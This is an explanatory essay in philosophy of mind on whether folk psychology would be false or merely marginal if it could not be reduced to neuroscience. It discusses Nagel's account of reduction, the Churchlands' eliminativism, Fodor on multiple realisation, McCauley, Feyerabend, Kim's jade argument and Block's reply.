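# Would folk psychology be false, or only marginal, if it could not be reduced to neuroscience?

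## Folk psychology, neuroscience and what a reduction is

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by what they believe, want, hope, fear and intend. For example, Anna gets up from her chair and looks through the peephole in her front door because she thinks someone is knocking. Almost everyone would accept this explanation without asking about her brain. But her getting up also has causes in her brain, which neuroscientists study. How the two accounts fit together is an old question in the philosophy of mind. One version of it is whether, if neuroscience could never yield the everyday account, talk of beliefs and desires would be false, true but of little consequence to science, or neither.

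In *What is Folk Psychology?*, Stich and Ravenscroft (1993) list what ordinary adults can do with folk psychology, which includes describing people and explaining and predicting what they do. Almost everyone, if asked, predicts that a motorist approaching a red light will stop, and she nearly always does. People also assent to generalisations when they hear them stated, for instance that a person at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one.

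One generalisation underlies Anna's case and a great many others: if someone wants p and believes that doing q will bring about p, then, other things equal, she will do q. Anna wants to find out who is there, believes that looking through the peep-hole will tell her, and looks. The clause "other things equal" is needed because Anna will stay put if she has a broken leg or owes the landlord rent.

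The states in the generalisation are propositional attitudes, mental states with a content that a that-clause can state. Anna can believe, hope or dread that someone is at the door, which are different attitudes to the same content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, common sense holds that beliefs have causes and effects and that they are about something. The explanation of why Anna goes to the door needs both properties, because her belief has to make her move, and it has to be about the door to make her go there rather than to the window.

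### Why many philosophers call it a theory

Saying "Anna thinks someone is knocking" doesn't feel like doing science, but the idea that it involves a theory goes back largely to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who presented it through an invented story in 1956. In the story, our ancestors can talk only about public objects and behaviour. A genius named Jones notices that people act intelligently even when they say nothing, and he proposes that inner episodes, something like silent speech, explain their behaviour. He teaches the others to apply this theory to one another. Later, with his coaching, they learn to report their own inner episodes without first observing their own behaviour.

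Sellars's story about Jones is fictional, but it shows that people could talk about their minds exactly as we do even if that talk were a hypothesis about unseen causes, much as talk of molecules is a hypothesis about the unseen causes of how gases behave. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that Jones's whole hypothesis might turn out to be wrong, and then every sincere report of a belief would be mistaken too.

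An obvious objection is that no one can state this theory or remember learning it. The usual reply comes from cognitive science, which explains many abilities by information that people use but cannot report. Speakers can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones long before they can state a rule of grammar, if they ever can. Our knowledge of minds might be tacit in the same way. The dispute over the word "theory" also matters less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who thinks folk psychology false needs only the weaker assumption that we have concepts of mental states and that these concepts attribute certain properties to them. If nothing has those properties, the concepts are empty, whether or not they belonged to a theory.

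The label is ambiguous, though, and *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994), the journal version of the same paper, is mainly about this ambiguity. In the internal sense, "folk psychology" refers to a body of information inside the head that is part of the machinery people use to predict one another. In the external sense, it refers to the theory implicit in what we say, which is either the platitudes about belief and desire that nearly everyone accepts or a tidy set of principles from which those platitudes follow.

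The difference between the internal and external senses affects whether folk psychology could be false. Suppose the machinery in the head contains only rules of procedure, like a recipe for tying shoelaces. A recipe can work well or badly, but it is neither true nor false, so folk psychology in the internal sense could not be a false theory. Whether the machinery is like that is an empirical matter. In the external sense, folk psychology can be true or false, because the platitudes are claims whatever the head contains. However, there may be several equally good ways to systematise the platitudes, and a critic who attacks the deeper notions of one systematisation may leave the others untouched. The external sense is still the better one for a question about truth, and the generalisation about wanting p and doing q is clearly a platitude.

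### Reduction, and the case of the ideal gas

One example of a reduction starts with the cooks' rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. As Millikan (2021) explains in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, chemists reduce this rule by identifying baking soda with NaHCO₃, the sour taste with the presence of hydrogen ions, and the stuff in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. The rule follows from these identifications and some chemistry about valences, and nobody concludes from this that baking soda never existed.

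The classic general account is by the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. Reduction, for Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), is the explanation of one theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by another theory that scientists usually devised for a different subject. The explanation takes the form of a deduction:

base theory + bridge principles ⊢ reduced theory

The sign ⊢ means that what is on its right follows logically from what is on its left. Bridge principles, a later name for what Nagel called additional assumptions, link a term of the reduced theory to terms of the base theory. They are necessary because, trivial exceptions aside, a law about temperature can't be validly deduced from premises that don't contain the word "temperature". So Nagel required *connectability*, which means that there are assumptions relating the missing terms to the base theory, and *derivability*,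 which means that the reduced theory's laws follow from the base theory together with these assumptions.

His worked case is the law of ideal gases, which relates a gas's pressure p, volume V and absolute temperature T. The base theory is Newton's mechanics, plus the hypothesis that a gas consists of tiny, perfectly elastic molecules in constant motion. Take N of them, each of mass m, in a cubical box of side L. (What follows is the schoolbook version of the derivation, which ignores collisions between molecules because they do not change the averages.) A molecule that hits a wall with speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed and gives the wall a momentum of 2mvₓ. It then has to cross the box and return before it can hit that wall again, which takes a time of 2L/vₓ. Its average force on the wall is the momentum divided by the time, mvₓ²/L. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the wall's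 area, L², gives the pressure:

p = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩ / V

where the angle brackets mark an average and V = L³. One statistical assumption is still missing, that motion in every direction is equally common. On that assumption ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of ⟨v²⟩, the average of the full squared speed, and so

pV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩ = ⅔N⟨½mv²⟩

The quantity ½mv² is a molecule's kinetic energy. This equation is already a law about gases, and it contains no temperature at all. Now add the bridge principle

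⟨½mv²⟩ = (3/2)kT

in which k is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number that converts temperature into energy. Substitute, the fractions cancel, and the result is

pV = NkT

which is the ideal gas law.

Nagel argued that the bridge principle linking temperature to the average kinetic energy of molecules is generally a claim open to evidence. If you instead redefine "temperature" to mean average kinetic energy, you derive a sentence that looks like the gas law but has a different meaning, because the original law was about what thermometers measure. Physicists can test the link by calculating the energy indirectly, from data on viscosity or heat flow, and comparing the results. Nagel allowed that the principle works as a convention in some presentations of the theory, but he denied that anyone could derive it from the meaning of the word "temperature" alone. He also required independent support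 for the premises of a reduction, since anyone can deduce a law from premises made up for the purpose.

A reduction of folk psychology would work the same way. Neuroscientists would need a law connecting some neural condition to some pattern of movement. They would also need bridge principles linking the neural condition to wanting p and believing that q brings about p, and linking the movement to doing q. The generalisation about Anna would then follow, and the everyday explanation of Anna would be no more threatened than the statement that a glass of milk is at 10 °C. Nagel observed that people who learn about molecules tend to conclude that the milk's temperature is an illusion, and he thought they mostly did so because they had not looked at how the reduction works.

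Philosophers also use "reduction" more loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, saying that x is reducible to y often means that x is nothing over and above y. This is a claim about what exists, whereas Nagel's concerns whether one theory can be derived from another. Much of the argument over folk psychology depends on whether a person can accept that the mind is nothing over and above the physical and still deny that any such derivation exists.

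### The corrected image

Nagel's model needed one amendment, because true premises cannot entail a false theory, and many of the theories that physicists count as reduced are, strictly, false. According to Galileo's law, a body near the ground falls with constant acceleration, but according to Newton's theory, its acceleration increases very slightly as it approaches the earth's centre. So Newton's theory, if true, cannot entail Galileo's law itself, only something close to it.

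Paul and Patricia Churchland, the most prominent critics of folk psychology, build their own account of reduction on such cases. Their main example in *Intertheoretic Reduction* (Churchland and Churchland 1999) is the reduction of Newton's laws of motion to Einstein's special relativity. If we add to relativity the false assumption that all bodies move much more slowly than light, we can derive laws that no experiment would distinguish from Newton's. They are still different laws, because in them a body has a mass only relative to a frame of reference, while in Newton's theory mass belongs to the body on its own. The derivation yields a corrected image of Newton's theory that is close enough to explain why the old theory worked.

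If the new theory need only yield an image of the old one, reduction comes in degrees. The Churchlands put light at one end, because it turned out to be electromagnetic waves and survived the discovery intact. They put phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off, at the other. Lavoisier's chemistry of oxygen contained nothing that resembled it even roughly, and chemists dropped it. Calling folk psychology irreducible is therefore a stronger claim than it was on Nagel's original model. It now means that neuroscience could not yield even a close image of folk psychology.

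### Money, and why many expect the reduction to fail

The main reason for expecting this is multiple realisation, the possibility that the same mental state is physically constituted in many different ways. Jerry Fodor illustrated the point in *Special Sciences* (1974) with Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. Where two kinds of coin have the same face value, people spend the debased kind and hoard the other. If the law is true, it holds of monetary exchanges, and every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some involve strings of wampum (shell beads used as currency in colonial North America), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. The physical side of a bridge principle for "monetary exchange" would therefore need a long list of unrelated items joined by "or". The list would also have to cover every possible form of money, because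 a law of nature has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. A single physical kind that matched monetary exchange would be, in Fodor's phrase, "an accident on a cosmic scale".

He thought psychology was in the same position. Different people, or one person at different times, may well reach the same psychological end by different neural means. Machines, which have no neurons, might have a psychology too. Bridge principles that pair each mental state with one neural kind would then be false. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* sets out the textbook reading of Nagel, on which reduction needs such principles because each concept of the old theory must be paired with a concept of the new one that applies to all the same things.

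If wanting p is always neural state A, B or C, and laws of neuroscience cover each of the three, the generalisation about wanting p follows logically. Fodor objected that a principle containing such a list is not a law. It is a law that friction causes heat, and a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrate, but it is not a further law that friction or sunlight on plants causes heat or carbohydrate. The strength of this objection depends on how strict one is about laws, and Fodor himself said that his reasons were not conclusive and that the question was finally empirical. Not everyone draws Fodor's conclusion. Millikan argues that if mental states are realised in many ways, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology are different sciences, and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim holds that each of them could reduce to its own physical base.

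Fodor's argument is compatible with physicalism, the view that nothing exists beyond the physical. Every exchange of money is a physical event, and every episode of wanting a beer may be a neural event, even if economics can't be derived from physics or psychology from neuroscience. Physicalists can therefore expect folk psychology to be irreducible, and many physicalist philosophers do.

### Three answers

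If folk psychology cannot be reduced to neuroscience, the history of science does not settle whether it is false. Phlogiston did not reduce to anything, and it does not exist. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism did not reduce to anything either, yet it survived. Churchland and Churchland recall that physicists spent decades trying to derive it from the mechanics of an all-pervading ether, and when they failed, they gave up the ether and kept the theory.

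One answer, eliminativism, is that folk psychology would be false and that beliefs and desires, like phlogiston and demons, would turn out not to exist. Paul Churchland defends eliminativism on the grounds that folk psychology explains too little, has not improved in centuries and fits badly with the neighbouring sciences. An eliminativist who argues from irreducibility has to show that folk psychology and neuroscience cannot both be true, which is a stronger claim than that folk psychology cannot be derived from neuroscience.

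Folk psychology might instead be true but marginal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers weeds as a comparison. Weeds exist, and a gardener who says that the path is full of them may be right, but botanists don't classify plants that way, because what counts as a weed depends on what people want in their gardens. Beliefs could be similar. Anna would really have thought that someone was knocking, but a mature science of the mind would have no use for that fact.

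Alternatively, folk psychology might be true and not marginal at all, if irreducible kinds can figure in real explanations, as Fodor thought money does in economics. We would then learn from the lack of a derivation how the sciences are related, but the explanation of why Anna went to the door would be no weaker.

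## The case that an irreducible folk psychology is false

Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) gives the best-known argument that beliefs and desires do not exist. Churchland calls folk psychology a "radically false theory" and expects a completed neuroscience to displace it. On his view, neuroscientists will describe the causes of behaviour in other terms rather than discover what beliefs are made of, and Anna's belief that someone was knocking will not be among those causes.

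Folk psychology can be false in this way only if it makes empirical claims, so Churchland begins by comparing its generalisations with laws of physics. Newton's second law is that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. It holds for any numbers in place of m and f, and it uses an arithmetical relation between them. One law of folk psychology is that anyone who fears that p wants p not to be the case. This law likewise holds for any proposition in place of p, but it uses a logical relation instead of an arithmetical one.

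He also holds that a theoretical term gets its meaning from the laws it appears in. On this view, "belief" means, roughly, a state that follows folk psychology's laws about beliefs. If no state comes close to following those laws, there are no beliefs.

Some critics object to this step in his argument. In *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, van der Burg and Eardley (2000) compare folk psychology to a collection of technologies, which people give up when something works better. They doubt that ordinary speakers could use neuroscience in everyday life at all. But Anna's neighbour, who says that she thinks someone is knocking, is making a claim as well as using a tool, and the claim can be false.

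### Three complaints

Churchland grants that ordinary people predict one another remarkably well. His first complaint is that folk psychology explains almost nothing about why we sleep, what mental illness is, how we recall what we need so quickly, or how someone on the run catches a ball.

A defender can answer that folk psychology was never a theory of sleep, just as Gresham's law was never a theory of unemployment, so neither is worse for leaving those things unexplained. This answer is fair for sleep but weaker for learning. In folk psychology, to learn something is to acquire and store propositional attitudes. But Churchland argues that children have to learn how to form and handle propositional attitudes, and they can't learn that skill by already using it. Fodor responds by proposing an inborn language of thought, which would give infants propositional attitudes from the start. So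 the objection about learning depends on a disputed claim about infants. Churchland himself says the explanatory failures show only that folk psychology is superficial, not yet that it is false.

The second complaint is that folk psychology has a poor historical record. People once applied it to most of nature, believing that the wind could be angry and the moon jealous. Over the last two or three thousand years they have confined it to humans and the higher animals. Churchland says that even there, we explain behaviour with it hardly better than Sophocles did.

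A long lack of improvement is weak evidence by itself, though. The cooks' rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour has not improved either, and it is true. Churchland replies that folk psychology, unlike a perfect theory, needs to change because it has so many unsolved problems. The complaint about stagnation is therefore only as strong as the complaint about unsolved problems.

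The third complaint is that folk psychology does not fit with the physical sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience give a connected account of what human beings are made of and how they came to be. This account already explains some of sensation and the control of movement. But the categories of belief and desire "stand magnificently alone", with no visible prospect of being reduced to it.

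### Where irreducibility comes in

Irreducibility therefore belongs to the third complaint, and it can't be decisive by itself because, as Churchland points out, three rival views predict it. Dualists expect it because they think the mind is not physical. Functionalists, who hold that what makes something a belief is its causal role and not what it is made of, expect it because of multiple realisation. Eliminativists expect it because they think folk psychology is too confused to reduce to anything.

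Still, irreducibility gives the argument some support. A theory with a poor record may deserve patience if it seems likely to reduce to an established science, but an irreducible folk psychology has no such prospect. Reduction is also the usual way that the entities of an old theory survive. If neuroscientists could derive a close analogue of folk psychology from their own theory, beliefs would be like light, which still exists and is now better understood, however poor the everyday theory of it was.

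We risk counting the same evidence twice if we treat irreducibility as a separate complaint. Churchland admits that no one can rule out a reduction, and he doubts that one will come largely because of folk psychology's explanatory failures and stagnation. His forecast of irreducibility therefore rests partly on the first two complaints, and it adds less to them than an independent finding would. His verdict is cautious. He says that a theory with this record is "a serious candidate for outright elimination" and that, given the facts, we need only take the possibility seriously.

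### The scale from reduction to replacement

In *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, the philosopher Robert McCauley (1986) explains how Paul Churchland places a theory on the scale from light to phlogiston. The reduction is smoother when more of the theory's important claims have counterparts in the new theory and when those counterparts are easier to find.

Patricia Churchland, in *Mind-brain reduction* (1982), adds more cases to the scale. The reduction of heat theory to the mechanics of molecules is near the smooth end, but the fit is imperfect because no single quantity in the new theory matches the old theory's entropy. Newton's mechanics is further from that end because, she says, if relativity is true, nothing has the kind of mass that Newton described. She counts even outright replacement as a kind of reduction, but in the usage Nagel began, a theory that leaves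 no image in its successor is irreducible.

The cases at the far end show what eliminativists have in mind:

- **Phlogiston.** In Lavoisier's chemistry, burning wood and rusting iron take in oxygen. The old theory had something coming out instead, so nothing in the new one could be phlogiston under another name.
- **Caloric.** This was supposed to be a weightless fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones and that no one can create or destroy. But anyone can go on producing heat by rubbing two things together. Physicists now treat heat as energy, and Patricia Churchland remarks that no one tries to save caloric by identifying it with the energy of molecules.
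- **Witches.** People in early modern Europe blamed illness and failed harvests on witches, who supposedly had their powers from the devil. The people whom the courts condemned were real. None of them had the powers, so none of them was a witch.

The last case is closest to what eliminativists say about the mind. Something in Anna's head made her get up, but on their view it was not a belief, because nothing in her head has the properties a belief must have.

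Anna may object that she can tell what she believes just by attending to her own mind. Patricia Churchland replies with another case from the far end of the scale. Ancient astronomers thought they could see a great sphere of stars turning around the earth every night. They were looking at something real but describing it with the concepts of a false theory, and Anna may be doing the same when she introspects.

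The scale has no sharp dividing line. She says that whether scientists describe an old entity as surviving in a new form or as never having existed depends partly on habit, on convenience and even on what will attract grants. She thinks this matters little as long as the new theory is better. But it matters a good deal to whether folk psychology is true, because in the middle of the scale "beliefs are not quite what we thought" and "there are no beliefs" may describe the same discovery. An eliminativist has to show that folk psychology belongs near the far end to show that it is false, and the absence of a smooth reduction doesn't establish that.

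### The argument in steps

In its boldest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and its laws fix what "belief" and "desire" mean.
2. It leaves most of mental life unexplained and has not improved in twenty-five centuries.
3. A completed neuroscience will explain human behaviour much better.
4. That neuroscience will not yield even a close image of folk psychology.
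5. If a much better theory yields no close image of an older theory with a poor record, the older theory is false and the things it posits do not exist.
6. So folk psychology is false, and there are no beliefs or desires.

The argument relies on premise 5 to get from "does not reduce" to "is false". The premise includes the words "with a poor record" because of cases like Maxwell's electromagnetism, which was true even though it did not reduce to mechanics. The conclusion is stronger than Churchland's own, since he claims only that the evidence makes it a serious possibility that folk psychology is false.

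A popular objection is that the conclusion refutes itself, because no one can believe that there are no beliefs. Churchland answers with a parallel that he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, a believer in vital spirit could have argued that if vital spirit did not exist, anyone denying it would be dead and so couldn't be saying anything meaningful. This argument assumes that only vital spirit could make a person alive, which is what the opponent denies. The objection about beliefs similarly assumes that only beliefs could give a sentence its meaning.

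Functionalists can accept premise 4 and reject premise 5. On their view, folk psychology describes how a mind is organised, neuroscience describes what one sort of mind is made of, and the two don't compete.

Churchland argues that defining mental states functionally can't show that folk psychology is true, because an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way. Some alchemists thought that spirits gave metals their properties, and that one spirit, mercury, made them shiny and made them melt under heat. When modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, which a substance is in if it reflects light, melts when heated and so on, whatever its atoms are like. Alchemy would then describe a level of organisation that chemistry can't reach, and it would be safe from refutation.

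That much seems right, but the alchemy story doesn't show that folk psychology is false either. Alchemy had problems that had nothing to do with atoms. Churchland mentions that the alchemists' gold was never as perfect as natural gold. If gold is whatever has all the outward properties of gold, their product failed by alchemy's own standard. Folk psychology would fail in a comparable way if people regularly didn't do what they wanted to do and believed they could do, even when nothing prevented them. Churchland's list of folk psychology's failures includes nothing like that.

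### Successive theories and levels of description

McCauley argues against premise 5 using the history that is supposed to support it. He distinguishes two relations between theories. One is between a theory and its successor at the same level of description, such as the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's chemistry. The other is between theories at different levels at the same time, such as cell biology and biochemistry. Roughly, a science is at a higher level if it deals with a narrower range of more highly organised systems, so psychology is at a higher level than neuroscience.

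Scientists do eliminate theories in favor of others at the same level, either in one revolution or gradually. Late medieval mechanics was eliminated gradually. Galileo kept its idea that some circular motion is natural, but by the time Newton had finished, nothing of it was left.

McCauley finds no precedent for a theory at one level eliminating a theory at another. When theories at neighbouring levels clash, scientists usually keep both and use the conflict to design new research. For example, linguists went on using Chomsky's transformational grammar although psychologists had important experimental evidence against it. McCauley also cites the philosopher William Wimsatt, who argues, contrary to eliminativists, that the harder it is to translate a higher-level theory into a lower-level one, the harder it is to do without it, because there is no other practical way to describe the regularities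 it covers.

If this is right, premise 5 is true of successive theories but not of theories at different levels, such as folk psychology and neuroscience, so the argument fails.

His claim about history may be too strong. People once explained seizures by demons, and doctors now explain them by events in the brain, which looks like a replacement from a lower level. McCauley could reply that demons and brain events were rival answers to the question of what causes seizures, and so belonged to the same level. But an eliminativist can say the same about Anna's belief and her brain events, since both are supposed to cause her to get up. The dispute is therefore partly about whether two theories are at different levels.

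Patricia Churchland had answered a version of the levels objection four years earlier. Some philosophers and psychologists had said that neuroscience could never take over the explanation of behaviour because it deals only with fine structural detail. She replied that nothing confines neuroscientists to single neurons. They were already modelling networks, and she expected them to develop concepts for a series of levels above the neuron.

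Paul Churchland sketched a theory that might replace folk psychology. It would represent the state of a brain as a solid figure in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how the figure moves and changes. A sentence that the person accepts would be a one-dimensional projection of the figure. The theory would explain learning and mental illness as well as behaviour. It would also explain why talk of beliefs works as well as it does, since a projection carries some information about the figure.

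He offered this as speculation, but a theory of that kind would compete with folk psychology to explain the same behavior, and McCauley's distinction would not protect folk psychology from it. In that case, however, a better explanation of why people like Anna do what they do, one that leaves no room for beliefs, would refute folk psychology, and the failed reduction would only be a sign that such a theory had arrived.

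McCauley also thinks folk psychology will probably be replaced. He expects the replacement to come from experimental cognitive psychology, which works at the same level as folk psychology, and he thinks only a faint image of our everyday views may survive. He shares the Churchlands' forecast but disagrees with them about whether irreducibility to neuroscience supports it.

### Bad explanations of real things

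Premise 5 also infers from a theory's falsity that the things it posits do not exist. That inference is open to doubt even if everyday explanations are mostly wrong. Ancient astronomers were wrong about what planets are and how they move, but most of the bodies they called planets are planets. Beliefs might likewise exist, and a later theory might describe them better.

Churchland's defence relies on premise 1. If the laws of folk psychology fix what "belief" means, and the laws are false, then the word refers to nothing. But a term can refer to something even if some of the laws that fix its meaning aren't exactly true. Otherwise, a single error about the planets would have meant that there were no planets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more lenient standard from the philosopher David Lewis, by which a mental term refers to nothing only if no state comes close to playing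 the role described by the platitudes about it.

By that standard, an eliminativist has to show that folk psychology is badly wrong about the main causes and effects of beliefs. Most of the first complaint is irrelevant to that, because someone who does not know why we sleep can still be right about why Anna went to the door.

One can also object that reducibility is a poor test of a theory's adequacy. Social psychologists explain behaviour by attitudes and intentions, and they test these explanations by experiment, without deriving them from facts about neurons. Their work develops folk psychology scientifically, which makes it harder to sustain the charge that folk psychology has stagnated. Churchland's later argument from artificial neural networks hardly affects this work, because that argument concerns whether the brain stores anything like sentences.

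The Churchlands reply to both points. Paul Churchland calls coherence with the rest of what we know "perhaps the final measure of any hypothesis". Patricia Churchland says that psychologists who build on everyday concepts often end up with wholly physiological answers or with new difficulties for those concepts.

Her point is empirical, and further research could confirm it. His point is too weak to support the argument, because a theory can cohere with physics without reducing to it. Economics is an example if Fodor is right, since nothing economists say about money contradicts what physicists say about paper and metal.

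The Churchlands may not want the boldest conclusion. Tümkaya (2022) reports in *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism* that they came to consider "revisionary materialism" a more accurate name for their position. A heavy revision would put folk psychology somewhere in the middle of the scale, where beliefs might survive in a different form.

### Feyerabend's argument from meaning

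The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend argued for a similar result in 1963 without using premise 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that everyday mental concepts are essentially non-physical, so calling something a thought already implies that it is not a physical process. If everything is physical, then nothing is a thought in that sense.

This argument does not depend on how much folk psychology explains. Discovering that a certain brain process occurs whenever someone has a certain thought would not answer it either. If the thought were the brain process, the brain process would have whatever non-physical character the word "thought" implies, and physicalism would be false. So a consistent physicalist has to drop the everyday concept. Feyerabend replied to those who complained that this breaks the rules of ordinary language. In a passage that Tümkaya quotes,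 he calls the common use of an idiom "an irrelevant historical accident". The idiom would count against materialism only if someone showed that it had advantages.

The reasoning is valid, but its first premise is doubtful. When Anna's neighbour explains why she went to the door, he assumes that her belief had causes and effects and was about the door. He doesn't need an opinion about what it was made of. Churchland's own account of meaning supports this, because none of the laws he lists mentions anything non-physical. People who believe in immaterial souls may think that beliefs are states of the soul, but that seems to be a further opinion about beliefs, like the opinions ancient astronomers had about the nature of the planets, and not part of what the word means.

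It is also unclear how far Feyerabend meant to go. Closer To Truth's *Feyerabend's Revisable, Disposable Mind* reports that, according to the scholar J. Shaw, Feyerabend wanted to show only that eliminating the mental was permissible, not that science would do it. In a 1980 postscript, Feyerabend added that a materialist language might carry more scientific information but be poorer in what connects mental life with art and other people.

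A physicalist who rejects Feyerabend's premise still has to explain how physical facts could make it true that Anna believed someone was knocking. Jaegwon Kim argues that only a reduction can explain this.

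## The case that a physicalist must reduce the mind or eliminate it

In *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989), Kim claims that "a physicalist has only two genuine options, eliminativism and reductionism". According to Kim, a physicalist who accepts that the mind exists must therefore reduce it. Anyone who dislikes both options can give up physicalism and become a dualist.

Kim thinks that our beliefs and desires move our bodies, and he takes this as a reason to expect a reduction. He does not conclude that folk psychology is false, only that a physical world would have no place for mental states if they were irreducible. An eliminativist can accept this conditional, add that mental states are irreducible, and conclude that there are none. Kim mentions that W. V. Quine had drawn this conclusion about states with content, such as beliefs.

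Kim argues against nonreductive physicalism, the view, held by Fodor among others, that the mind is physical but irreducible. Van Gulick (2001), in *Reduction, Emergence and Other Recent Options on the Mind/Body Problem*, describes it as more or less the majority view among philosophers of mind. Van Gulick points out that Kim and the dualists both assume that something is physical only if it is reducible. They disagree about whether the mind is reducible. Nonreductive physicalists reject the assumption, so Kim needs an argument for it.

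### Minds that do nothing

Kim begins with Donald Davidson, who argued in 1970 that every mental event is a physical event, although there are no strict laws about the mental. For Davidson, one event causes another only if a strict law covers the pair, and all strict laws are physical. Suppose an event in Anna's brain is also her belief that someone is knocking. On Davidson's view, the event causes what it does because of its physical properties. Kim argues that it would then have the same effects if it were the belief that it is raining, or not a belief at all. Beliefs would exist, but nothing would happen because they are beliefs, and Kim thinks this is barely different from eliminativism.

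Davidson could object that nobody can change Anna's belief without changing her brain, because he also held that the mental *supervenes* on the physical, meaning that there is no mental difference without a physical difference. Kim answers that supervenience is a separate thesis, and he doubts that it helps. On one popular version, any two possible worlds that are exactly alike physically are exactly alike mentally. That version allows a world that differs from ours only in the position of one hydrogen atom in deep space to contain no minds, whereas physicalists presumably want Anna's mind to depend on physical facts nearer to her.

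They could say instead that particular mental properties depend on particular physical ones. But Kim argues that this amounts to accepting laws that connect the two, and such laws are what a reduction needs. He also thinks that without these specific connections, we would have to accept that the physical facts fix the mental facts for no reason.

### Jade

The usual argument against reduction is from multiple realisation. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, turns this argument against its proponents.

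Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. "Jade is green" looks like a law of nature, and people have seen a great many green samples. But suppose every sample turns out to have been jadeite. We would then have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and no evidence about nephrite, so the samples wouldn't support "Jade is green" in the way that instances of a law should.

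Philosophers call a generalisation projectible if observing instances of it gives us reason to expect the next case to be like them. Ned Block uses a medical example to show the problem with categories that combine unlike things. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also counts as having "arthritis or lupus". If these cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps people who have arthritis or lupus, they would confirm that it helps people with lupus, even though nobody has studied them.

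Joining things with "or" makes it hard to generalise about them only when they are not alike in the relevant ways. Every emerald is either an African emerald or a non-African emerald, and we can still generalise about emeralds because they are alike in those ways.

Kim applies this to pain:

1. One kind of physical state realises pain in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians.
2. By the laws of nature, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of these states.
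3. The states are too unlike one another to form a scientific kind, as opponents of reduction insist.
4. Regularities about pain hold because of the physical states that realise it.
5. So evidence about human pain gives us little reason to expect the same of Martian pain.
6. So pain in general is not a scientific kind.

Suppose, for instance, that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. If the pains do this because of how human brains are wired, we shouldn't expect the same of Martians, whose brains are wired differently.

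A functionalist may answer that pain is the more abstract property of being in some state or other that plays the role of pain. Kim replies that if only three states can play the role, then being in a state that plays it is just being in one of the three, and describing them abstractly does not make them any more alike.

Kim also gives a causal version of the argument. Scientists sort things into kinds by what they can cause. Kim argues that a particular pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it, because otherwise new powers would appear from nowhere. He calls this the Causal Inheritance Principle. If the physical states that realise different pains have different powers, the pains do too, and they do not belong to one kind.

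Opponents of reduction therefore face a dilemma. If the mixed list of physical states is a respectable kind after all, it can serve in a bridge principle, and pain reduces. If it isn't, pain in general is not a kind either, and psychology breaks up into the psychology of humans, of reptiles and of Martians. Each of these can have its own reduction, with bridge principles of the form

S → (M ↔ P)

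which means that if a creature belongs to species S, it has mental property M if and only if it has physical property P. Kim calls these reductions local. He thinks that neuroscientists already look for them, and that physicalists should expect to find them.

One objection is that brains differ even within a species, and that one person's brain changes with age, learning and injury. Kim replies that human brains are probably similar enough for the research to succeed, and that if they were not, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's own neurobiology. This protects his metaphysics, but a reduction that holds only for one person at one time would be of little use for explaining other people, and people apply the generalisations of folk psychology to everyone.

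Pereboom and Kornblith (1991), in *The metaphysics of irreducibility*, object that Kim's local reductions are a form of eliminativism, because they leave the pains of different species with nothing in common. Kim answers that the pains share a pattern of causes and effects, which is all that functionalists claimed they shared. He concedes that on one version of his view there is no property of pain in general. But "pain" still expresses a concept, as "jade" does, and there are still pains. A jeweller who says that a ring is made of jade can be right even though jade is not one mineral. The jade argument therefore threatens the idea that one science could cover all pains, but it does not make it false that Anna is in pain.

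### Teacups and pens

Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, accepts much of this but thinks that the physical states may have more in common than either Kim or Fodor supposes. He argues that the laws of nature limit the ways of building a thinker. He calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk in Disney films, but in the real world anything that thinks needs more structure than a teacup. Evolution, learning and deliberate design must all work within these limits, so they are likely to produce similar results in different materials.

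One of his examples is a finding by the psychologist Roger Shepard. If you like a new fruit, you will probably pick another that resembles it. Shepard found that the probability of generalising this way falls roughly exponentially with distance in a psychological space, where similar things are close together. The pattern fits data on pigeons seeing colours and on people hearing Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build this pattern into a creature, given some simple assumptions about its needs. We can therefore expect to find it in creatures that evolve in future, whatever their brains are made of.

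Other facts about the mind depend more on how our brains happen to work. Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the missing hand when someone touches their cheek, because the areas of the cortex that receive signals from the hand and the cheek are adjacent. We have little reason to expect this in Martians. Block concludes that whether pain or perception is a kind depends on which of its properties we want to predict, and that being a kind is a matter of degree. Bolender (1995), in *Is Multiple Realizability Compatible with Antireductionism?*, also rejects Kim's dilemma, arguing that kinds are partly conventional and that the physical and mental sciences draw them somewhat differently.

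Block admits that nobody knows how tight the limits on building a mind are, so his reply shows only that Kim's conclusion may be wrong. But the jade argument is weakest for humans, who have similar brains and a common ancestry, and folk psychology is mostly about humans.

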